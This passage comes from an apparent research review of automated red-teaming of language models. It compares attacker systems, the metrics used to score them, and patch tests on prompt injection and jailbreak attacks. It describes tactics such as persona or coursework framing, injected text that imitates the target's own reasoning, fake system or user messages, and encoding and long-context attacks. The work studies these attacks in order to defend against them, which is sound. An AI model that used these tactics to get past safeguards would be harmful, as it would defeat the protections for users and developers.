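Xiong and colleagues come closer to testing whether diagnosis helps when the number of attempts is matched. Their attacker, SIR, targets agents that operate a computer. The basic version combines attack principles from a fixed list and makes up to ten attempts per task without learning from them. The full version also makes up to ten, but a second model diagnoses each failure and turns the diagnosis into a new principle in a library shared by all 50 tasks. Programs check the results, and an attack counts as a success only if the agent also finishes the user's task.

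| Target | No learning from failures | Learning from diagnosed failures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% | 20 |

These gains are large for the same number of attempts, but they combine the effects of diagnosis and a strategy library, because a diagnosis of one failure can help with every later task. A second test suggests that the library accounts for most of the gain. Xiong and colleagues froze the library, turned off diagnosis, and made one attempt at each of 50 new tasks. The library raised success by 20, 8 and 20 points on the three agents, compared with the original principles alone. Diagnosing failures was evidently a good way to fill the library, but it is still unclear whether it helps much with the next attempt at the same task.

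### Better thinking or better information

A diagnosis could improve the next attack in two ways. The critic may reason well about a record that the proposer also has, or it may have information about the failure that the proposer lacks. Only the first would support the view that reflection makes attackers stronger. If the second explains the improvement, a developer should spend less effort on the critic and more on recording what the target did.

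The experiments by Kang and colleagues favour information as the explanation, because success changed with what the model was shown while the model itself stayed the same. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the target's reasoning contains thinking as well as facts. If the target has written down why it distrusted an email, the critic can copy that conclusion, but it has to work out the reason itself when the text is removed.

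Research on other kinds of agents mostly finds the same. *DecompGym* (2026) had agents write optimisation programs and reflect on their failures. Their next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the feedback identified the defect, and in 25 of 64 when they learned only that the solution had missed its target. The agents reflected both times, so whether they reflected can't explain the difference, though the second kind of failure may be harder to fix.

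In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 181 failed attempts to fix software bugs and retried each with different information. A plain retry succeeded 29.8% of the time. Adding the transcript of the failure raised this by about 9 points, and adding a lesson that the model wrote from the same transcript raised it by about 7, but neither gain was statistically significant. The lesson required an extra model call and did no better than the raw transcript. In a text-classification test in *MoMHa* (2026), an optimiser given only scores reached 41.0% accuracy. Adding a written summary lowered accuracy to 34.9%, while full records of each run raised it to 57.0%.

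But more information doesn't always help much. In an ablation in *IterInject* (2026), a paper on indirect prompt injections, repeatedly refining a good starting template succeeded on 66.7% of one set of attacks. Giving the attacker the complete history of its attempts raised that to only 69.2%.

Written reflection can make the next attempt worse. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao et al., 2026) gave agents six attempts at computer tasks, with or without a written account of their failures. Reflexion, a well-known reflection method, beat plain retries in four of six settings and did worse in two. On shopping tasks, it raised success from 39% to 55% with one model and lowered it from 50% to 46% with another. A wrong diagnosis can keep an agent on a failing approach, whereas a fresh attempt might find a different one by luck. On simulated household tasks, agents that always saw their reflections succeeded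 76.1% of the time, and agents that never saw them succeeded 74.6% of the time. Agents that saw them before about three-quarters of their retries did best, at 81.3%. An attacker might also do better if it sometimes ignored its own diagnosis.

Small models seem to gain least from reflection. According to *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model scored 6.1 points lower with reflection than with independent attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model did equally well either way, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

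On balance, information is the better-supported explanation. But the red-teaming evidence comes mainly from one paper with incomplete methods, and coding agents often get more useful feedback than attackers do. A failing test often points to the fault, while a refusal may give no reason. Careful thinking could help more when the record of a failure contains less information.

### An experiment to separate them

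Researchers could test both explanations by starting from the same failures and varying the record and the thinking independently:

1. Collect failed attacks on several targets whose full reasoning is readable, such as open-weight reasoning models.
2. For each failure, prepare three records: the score alone, the visible transcript, and the transcript with the target's reasoning.
3. For each record, vary the critic's work. In one condition there is no critic. In another it writes a diagnosis immediately, and in a third it reasons at length first.
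4. Give the record and any diagnosis to the same separate proposer, which writes one new attack. Run it from the original starting point.

The proposer always has the record of the failed attack, so a diagnosis adds reasoning but no new facts. If information matters, the success rate should rise as the record gets fuller, even without a critic. If reasoning matters, having the critic reason longer about the same record should raise the success rate. The two could also interact, for instance if long reasoning helps only when the record is poor.

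The experiment needs two controls. In one, the proposer makes a fresh attempt and is given no information about the failure. In the other, it receives a false diagnosis, such as one written for a different failure. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) show why the second control is needed in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They gave a prompt optimiser deliberately wrong answers and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of three datasets, probably because the feedback mostly improved general instructions and rarely taught the model anything about a particular question. An attacker might similarly benefit from any confident suggestion to try something different.

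Even a useful diagnosis may be wrong about the cause. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) therefore requires the attacker to commit to a hypothesis before each attempt, and a success confirms the hypothesis only if the attack worked as predicted. Developers have a particular reason to copy this rule, because a lucky success shows only that a weakness exists, while a correct diagnosis also indicates what to fix.

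The experiment would have to be large. In the bug-fixing study by Ye and colleagues, 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved under every condition and 17 were solved under all of them, so well over a third of the failures revealed no difference between the conditions. They estimate that detecting effects below about 10 points would take more than their 75 tasks. The 5.9-point advantage from using the target as critic is well below that, and adding new tasks would help much more than repeating the same few many times.

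## Whether stronger attackers find new kinds of failure or more examples of known ones

A strong attacker may find new failures or repeat known ones, and it can find something new at four levels:

- A new prompt is a new piece of text, which may use exactly the same method as an old one.
- A new tactic is a new way of building an attack, such as a different framing or a different disguise for the request.
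- A new failure mode is a weakness in the target that earlier attacks did not exploit.
- A new harmful behaviour is something the target does that testers had not thought to look for.

A reader can see at a glance whether two prompts differ, but telling two tactics apart takes some judgement. A failure mode is a property of the target model, so identifying one takes an experiment. A new prompt or tactic doesn't necessarily reveal a new failure mode, since two tactics that look unrelated may exploit the same weakness. An old tactic may also expose a weakness in a model whose developer thought the problem was solved.

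### A worked example

Suppose that attacker A breaks 90 of 100 goals through three weaknesses, and attacker B breaks 60 through nine. Suppose also that B's nine weaknesses include A's three, which account for half of B's successes. The numbers are invented:

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved before any fixes | 90 | 60 |
| Weaknesses found | 3 | 9 |
| Goals achieved after the developer fixes A's three | 0 | 30 |
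| Goals achieved after the developer fixes B's nine | 0 | 0 |

Before any fixes, A is the better guide to how exposed the model is, because it shows that an attacker can achieve at least 90 goals. It also gives the developer more examples to train on, with an average of 30 per weakness compared with fewer than seven from B. Once the developer fixes the three weaknesses that A exploits, A never succeeds but B still achieves 30 goals, so a developer who had only A would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

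This depends on the overlap between the weaknesses A and B find. If B had missed A's three, fixing all nine of B's would not prevent any of A's 90 successes, and the developer would need both attackers. In practice, B might also score above 30 after the first three fixes, because it could reach some of its lost goals through the other six weaknesses. Attackers usually stop at the first success on each goal, so the original test wouldn't show whether a second route existed.

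*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a real case of the same trade-off. In tests of a prompt-injection system called ASPIRE, a search that only refined attacks that already worked had a success rate of 45.5%, while one that only explored had 40.0%. But the exploring search found 81 unique vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for the refining search. These 81 are not all separate failure modes, because ASPIRE counts each combination of a consequence, a method and an environment as one vulnerability, so a method that works in several environments is counted several times.

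### What a success rate leaves out

Attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of goals can't distinguish between attackers that succeed in different ways. It also counts only the harmful behaviours those goals cover, so discovering a new one would not raise an attacker's score.

A third problem is that a success rate covers only the tactics the attacker tried. Damianakis and Psounis formalize this by defining, for each class of technique, the share of test scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker limited to that class. The target's robustness is the lowest of these shares. A test that omits some classes can overstate that minimum but never understate it. If a target survives 90%, 80% and 35% of the time against three classes, a test that leaves out the last one will report 80% instead of 35%.

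General attackers do miss things in this way. In the same paper, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived in 60% of scenarios against an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but it evidently used its attempts on others.

Success rates can also mislead developers about defences. Of three prompt-injection defences tested with ASPIRE, PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

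### Comparing attacks with a list of known tactics

One test of novelty is to label every successful attack using a taxonomy of known tactics, then see which tactics an attacker covers and which attacks fit none of them. Damianakis and Psounis use PIATLAS, which sorts prompt injections by how their text is constructed. Its six classes cover features such as the text's apparent source, the reason it gives for complying and the form of response it asks for. The classes contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

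The AutoPI attacker writes one injection for each sub-technique, then uses a judge's diagnosis to rework the ones that fail. It stops at the first success in each scenario. A separate procedure labels every attacker's successful injections by their text alone, regardless of the intended technique. Coverage is the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one success.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, AutoPI found working injections for over 90% of the techniques in the taxonomy with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. None of the three adaptive attackers it was compared with exceeded 65%. Each attacker had as many attempts as time and computing power allowed, so these figures don't compare equal budgets. Damianakis and Psounis also found that reworking one strong starting attack needed fewer attempts to succeed than sweeping through the taxonomy, but covered fewer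 techniques.

AutoPI has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that scores them. Blind labelling reduces this problem, and the researchers also compare attackers at equal numbers of successes and with a measure that doesn't use the taxonomy. A more basic limit is that coverage only counts known tactics, so an attacker could reach 100% without inventing a new one.

Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. Almost every attack belongs to a known class when there are only six, but a modest variation may look new when there are 132 sub-techniques. Labelling is therefore a good way to reject claims of novelty, since an attack that matches a known sub-technique is not a new tactic, but a much weaker way to confirm them.

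People also concentrate on familiar tactics. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the dialogues from a human red-teaming challenge into seven families of jailbreak. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues (51.0%). An attacker model that relies mostly on role-play may therefore be no more repetitive than human red-teamers.

### Measuring how much attacks differ

A diversity score doesn't require a list of tactics. The most common method turns each prompt into an embedding and averages the distance between pairs of embeddings. This takes little compute, but prompts that differ in meaning can still use the same trick, as with X-Teaming's plans. Damianakis and Psounis point out that superficial edits can also raise the score.

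Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that embedding distances were high even when an attacker's prompts clustered in a few categories of harm. They propose a categorical distance instead. A safety classifier assigns each prompt to a category, and a pair scores 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of prompts in each category, the average for randomly drawn pairs is about

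1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

Prompts split evenly between two categories score 0.5, and a 95–5 split scores about 0.1, so an attacker that keeps asking about one subject gets a low score. But the categories describe what the prompts ask for, so an attacker that used a single tactic for every kind of harm would still get a high score.

Damianakis and Psounis measure how much two attacks differ in tactics with the Jaccard distance, which is the number of techniques only one of the attacks uses divided by the number either uses. If one attack uses techniques *a* and *b* and another uses *b* and *c*, two of the three techniques appear in only one attack, so the distance is about 0.67. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it again requires a taxonomy and accurate labels.

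AutoRISE, the coding-agent system that edits its own attack program, counts a prompt as novel if it differs enough from every prompt in the last three cycles. A method that the agent dropped for four cycles and then revived could therefore count as new again. Zhou and colleagues support their claim that AutoRedTeamer's test cases are diverse with a plot of embeddings, in which they cover a wider area than PAIR's. The plot is reasonable evidence that the prompts vary, but little evidence of how many weaknesses they exploit.

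### The patch test

The most direct way to compare the kinds of failure two attackers find is to train the target to resist the first attacker's successful prompts, then run the second attacker against it. If the second attacker now fails, the two probably exploited the same weaknesses. If it still succeeds, it may have found others.

Yun and colleagues come closest to running this test. They compare two ways of training an attacker, giving each the same number of queries during training. GFlowNet aims to produce a varied sample of successful prompts. Active Attacks does the same, but periodically trains the target to refuse all the prompts found so far and resets the attacker to its original weights. Prompts that used to work stop earning rewards, so the reset attacker has to look for different ones.

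The researchers then trained a target on each attacker's prompts and attacked it with the other's. The target trained on GFlowNet's prompts still failed on 31.28% of those from Active Attacks, while the target trained on prompts from Active Attacks failed on only 0.07% of GFlowNet's. We would expect this pattern if Active Attacks had found nearly everything GFlowNet found and much more, like attacker B in the worked example.

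The result is probably better evidence about harmful behaviours than about tactics. The sample prompts are mostly plain harmful questions, and the two attackers differ largely in the subjects they cover. GFlowNet's examples all concern finding where someone lives, while those from Active Attacks also cover violence and hate. The targets in the main experiments were small, at 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and training may also have made them refuse more in general. Yun and colleagues found no loss on six standard benchmarks, but none of them tests whether the models refuse harmless requests.

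A full patch test would include fresh attacks from the first attacker to check whether the fix worked. If those still succeed, the second attacker's success isn't evidence of a new kind of failure. The test would also include harmless requests to check whether the target had simply learned to refuse everything unusual. The researchers should let the second attacker adapt to the trained target and repeat the test with the attackers' roles swapped.

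They would also need the second attacker's success rate before the fix, because a fix can create weaknesses as well as remove them. Damianakis and Psounis cite a developer whose training data included machine-written injections that clustered on two templates. After training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

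OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks provides partial evidence from a much larger model. OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each broad area and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the best case. The training protected against attacks well beyond the exact prompts it used, which suggests that many of GPT-Red's attacks exploit the same weaknesses.

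The people who wrote attacks for the 2025 competition serve as a second attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted all their attacks, although the scoring program wrongly marked one as a success. This suggests that they had found few weaknesses that OpenAI's training left open. But they had written the attacks for earlier models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6. On the outside benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts still broke GPT-5.6 Sol about a fifth of the time. OpenAI also doesn't report results for an otherwise identical GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the effect of those attacks can't be separated from the effects of other changes to the model.

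### Evidence that attackers repeat known tactics

The reasoning attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues tested mostly used the strategies suggested in their instructions, with "little additional creativity", perhaps only because they were following those instructions. The experiment shows that these attackers didn't need new tactics to succeed, but not whether they could have found any.

A trained attacker without such a list is a better test. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an attacker has few successes to learn from when its target refuses nearly everything. The method, Curriculum of Models, first trains the attacker against a modified copy of the target that rarely refuses. When the attacker's average score is high enough, training moves to a copy that refuses more, and the final stage uses the original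 target.

A separate attacker was trained for each of four dangerous requests, chosen because an untrained attacker had failed on them in thousands of attempts. The targets were gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, and Gemma was tested both with and without reasoning. Curriculum of Models had a higher average success rate than direct training and another reward method in all twelve combinations of request and target. On gpt-oss-120b, 26% to 61% of its attempts succeeded, while direct training succeeded on only one of the four requests. On Gemma, some of its average success rates were below 1%.

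This attacker was stronger than its rivals by any measure, but when Burzyński and colleagues read its successful prompts against Gemma with reasoning, they found that separate training runs had arrived at similar strategies. The prompts often gave the target an expert or teaching role and presented the request as coursework or research. The researchers note that these prompts resemble persona attacks, which others had described by 2023. In the run they followed from start to finish, the prompts moved away from openly adversarial scenarios and towards academic ones as the target became harder.

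This is the clearest example of a stronger attacker finding more successes of a familiar kind, but the evidence is limited. Burzyński and colleagues inspected prompts without counting tactics, and every run started from the same 9-billion-parameter model, which may have led the runs towards the same tactics. The training also penalised moving too far from the original model, which could discourage unusual prompts. Removing the penalty didn't obviously help, because two of the three runs without it ended up with almost no variety in their output.

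Other systems also rely on a few methods. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 80% of the stored examples in PIMiner, which builds a strategy library for prompt injection, come from two of its seven strategies. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that earlier strategy discovery, including AutoDAN-Turbo's, produced only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. It argues for systematically searching combinations of known requests, tactics and styles.

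Much of what looks new may be a combination of known techniques. PIATLAS labelled existing prompt injections and found that the median template used three techniques from two classes. An attacker who knows 34 techniques can form 5,984 different sets of three without inventing any. Most of these sets would probably not work, but a small number of known techniques could still produce many attacks that look new.

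Whether an attack reveals a new kind of failure or another example of a known one matters for training as well as for counting failures. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work on jailbreaks in which a model resisted unseen attacks better when the same amount of training data covered more attack skills. This suggests that new jailbreaks largely reuse known skills, because otherwise training on those skills wouldn't help against unseen attacks. A developer could therefore label each new attack with its component skills and add it to the training data only if it contributes a missing one.

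### New to the system or new to the field

Several papers claim that their systems discover new attacks, but most count an attack as new if it wasn't already in the system's own library. For example, AutoRedTeamer added eight attacks to its library, most of which came from published research. Zhou and colleagues call two of the eight novel, one based on logic puzzles and the other on obscure cultural references. These may be new tactics, but the paper includes no test of whether they exploit a weakness that the published attacks missed.

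*ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a system for long jailbreak conversations, reports that two of its eight most frequent tactics were not on its initial list. One appeared in the final set for 67% of the 24 attacker-target pairings, and the other for 50%. Both names refer to building up context step by step, which is also the central idea of Crescendo (2024), so the tactics are probably new to this system rather than to the field.

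In the JailbreakSkill result that Wen and colleagues highlight as novel, the attacker presents a request as an unfinished document for the target to complete. But their starting library already had code-completion and table-filling skills, and the document version looks like a variation on these. A variation can still matter to a developer if the existing defence doesn't cover it.

Transfer to other models is evidence that an attack exploits a general weakness, but not that the weakness is new. On 55 prompts from a separate benchmark, one of JailbreakSkill's evolved skills succeeded 49.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, where it evolved, and 70.9% of the time on each of two other models. The skill evidently exploits something the three models have in common, but an old tactic could do the same.

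AutoRISE's unrestricted agent made larger changes. In the 30-cycle comparison, it wrote eight programs for constructing prompts and code that chose among them by category of harm. Gautam and colleagues describe each program as a fusion of two or more of the nine starting techniques, so only the structure of the attack was new to AutoRISE.

The encoding and long-context methods that worked against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini also had precedents. Encoding was one of the starting techniques, and researchers had published long-context attacks based on many examples in 2024. The agent's instructions also listed techniques and gave hints about frontier models, so the agent may not have thought of either method unaided.

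Even so, the methods seem to reach different weaknesses from the ones that worked on easier targets. Gautam and colleagues turned each of their two long runs into a set of 200 prompts and tested both sets on five models that neither run had used:

| Target | Prompts from the run on moderately defended models | Prompts from the run on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% |
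| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% |

The first set does much better on GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4-mini, and the second on the other three targets. This suggests that they exploit different weaknesses, because if one set were simply better written, it should win on every target. The most natural explanation is that developers had largely fixed, in those three models, the weaknesses the first set exploits but not the ones the second set exploits. A tactic that researchers already know can therefore still reveal a weakness that a particular developer hasn't fixed, which is more useful to that developer than a tactic that is only new to researchers.

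GPT-Red has the strongest claim to have found a new tactic. It learned to write text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats an injected instruction as its own earlier decision. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack independently and that it was novel at the time, and credits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell with discovering it in concurrent work. The concurrent discovery makes it less likely that the attack was a quirk of OpenAI's training, but also suggests that people could have found it without GPT-Red.

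It also passes a rough version of the patch test. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 substantially to resist injections, but without attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks in a test set of this kind, so training on older attacks had left the weakness almost completely open. After later training, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red generated the test set, which OpenAI describes as one of its hard evaluations, so GPT-5.1 may resist more than 5.2% of typical attacks.

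It is harder to say whether the failure mode was new. Damianakis and Psounis describe research showing that models can treat injected text as the user's when it is written in the user's style, even if its formatting marks it as coming from a tool. Fake system messages, fake user messages and fake reasoning may all work because the model judges who wrote a passage partly by how it sounds. If so, GPT-Red found a new way to exploit a known weakness. But the training result suggests that the failure mode was new, since defences against older versions of the attack evidently did little against this one.

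OpenAI reports that simple attempts to override earlier instructions appeared early in training, while attacks that imitated the target's reasoning emerged only after the defenders had improved. AutoRISE's agent likewise turned to other methods only after its starting techniques had stalled. A capable attacker can succeed against a weak target without trying anything new, so tests on easy targets will tend to underestimate what it could find.

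### Rewarding variety directly

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, published in December 2024, was OpenAI's earlier attempt to reward variety as well as success. Its method uses a language model to generate many different goals, each with its own test of success, and then trains an attacker to achieve them.

The attacker scored well on the usual diversity measures, but the researchers read its output and found that it often relied on a small set of tactics. They therefore had it write several attacks in sequence while seeing the earlier ones, and rewarded each new attack for succeeding and for differing from the others. They also designed a measure of difference that focuses on style and tactics rather than subject. They report that the attacks remained effective and were considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods.

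Quality-diversity search keeps a grid of good attacks that differ in specified ways, rather than looking for one best attack. In MAP-Elites, the standard version, each cell of the grid holds the best solution found so far with a particular combination of features. The program changes an existing solution, works out which cell the result belongs in, and keeps it if it is better than the one already there. A weak attack stays in the grid if no other attack has the same combination of features, so it can serve as the starting point for a better one.

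Rainbow Teaming applied this to language models in 2024. Methods of this type can do badly when they are given fixed goals. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on HarmBench, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of goals with Llama 3.1 70B, while PAIR succeeded on 60%. Rainbow Teaming was therefore a poor way to achieve those particular goals, but the comparison doesn't show how many weaknesses it would find without fixed goals.

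Its successors differ mainly in how they define variety. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles, and trains several attackers because one tends to cover only part of the grid. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies and labels each cell with a strategy and an encoding. This makes the results easier for a developer to sort but leaves a smaller space to search.

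As with a taxonomy, a search over a preset grid can fill every cell but can't add a row for a tactic that nobody has named. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their text. This leaves room for unexpected groups, but it could mistake different wording for a different tactic.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. This requires a judge that can distinguish the two. Active Attacks avoids this problem because an attack stops earning reward once the target resists it, whether or not anyone has named it. Fixing weaknesses during the search may therefore give attackers a better incentive to find new failure modes than any diversity score, but only if the fixes generalise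 beyond the training prompts.

### Searching for behaviours nobody listed

All of these attackers start with some description of what counts as harm. AutoRedTeamer can write its own test cases from the names of 314 risk categories. This gives it more freedom than a list of goals, but it would still miss harmful behaviour outside those categories.

Auditing agents have a more open task, because they look for misbehaviour without a fixed list. Burzyński and colleagues mention two approaches. Petri, released in 2025, uses an auditor model to create realistic scenarios, including background information and simulated tools, that might bring out misaligned behaviour. Rahn and colleagues (2026) search for categories of question that consistently make a model depart from its intended character. A category is closer to a failure mode than a single prompt is, because it describes a pattern that a developer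 could try to fix.

It is unclear how much planning, reflection or memory would help these agents. Planning should matter more for an auditor than for writing a single jailbreak prompt, because the auditor has to build a believable situation over many steps. A record of past findings could keep the auditor from reporting the same problem repeatedly. Reflection might help less, because an ordinary, harmless answer gives the auditor less to diagnose than a refusal does.

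Testing this would require running the same auditor model with and without each component, on an equal budget. Attack success rate can't be the score, because there is no list of goals to divide by. Researchers could instead train several models to have hidden bad habits, without telling the auditor what they are, and count how many it identifies. They could then run the same auditors on an ordinary model, have people confirm the reported problems and merge duplicates, and count how many were missing from the developer's own list. The first test has known answers but covers only habits the researchers thought to plant. The second could reveal unexpected behaviour, but nobody would know how much the auditors had missed.
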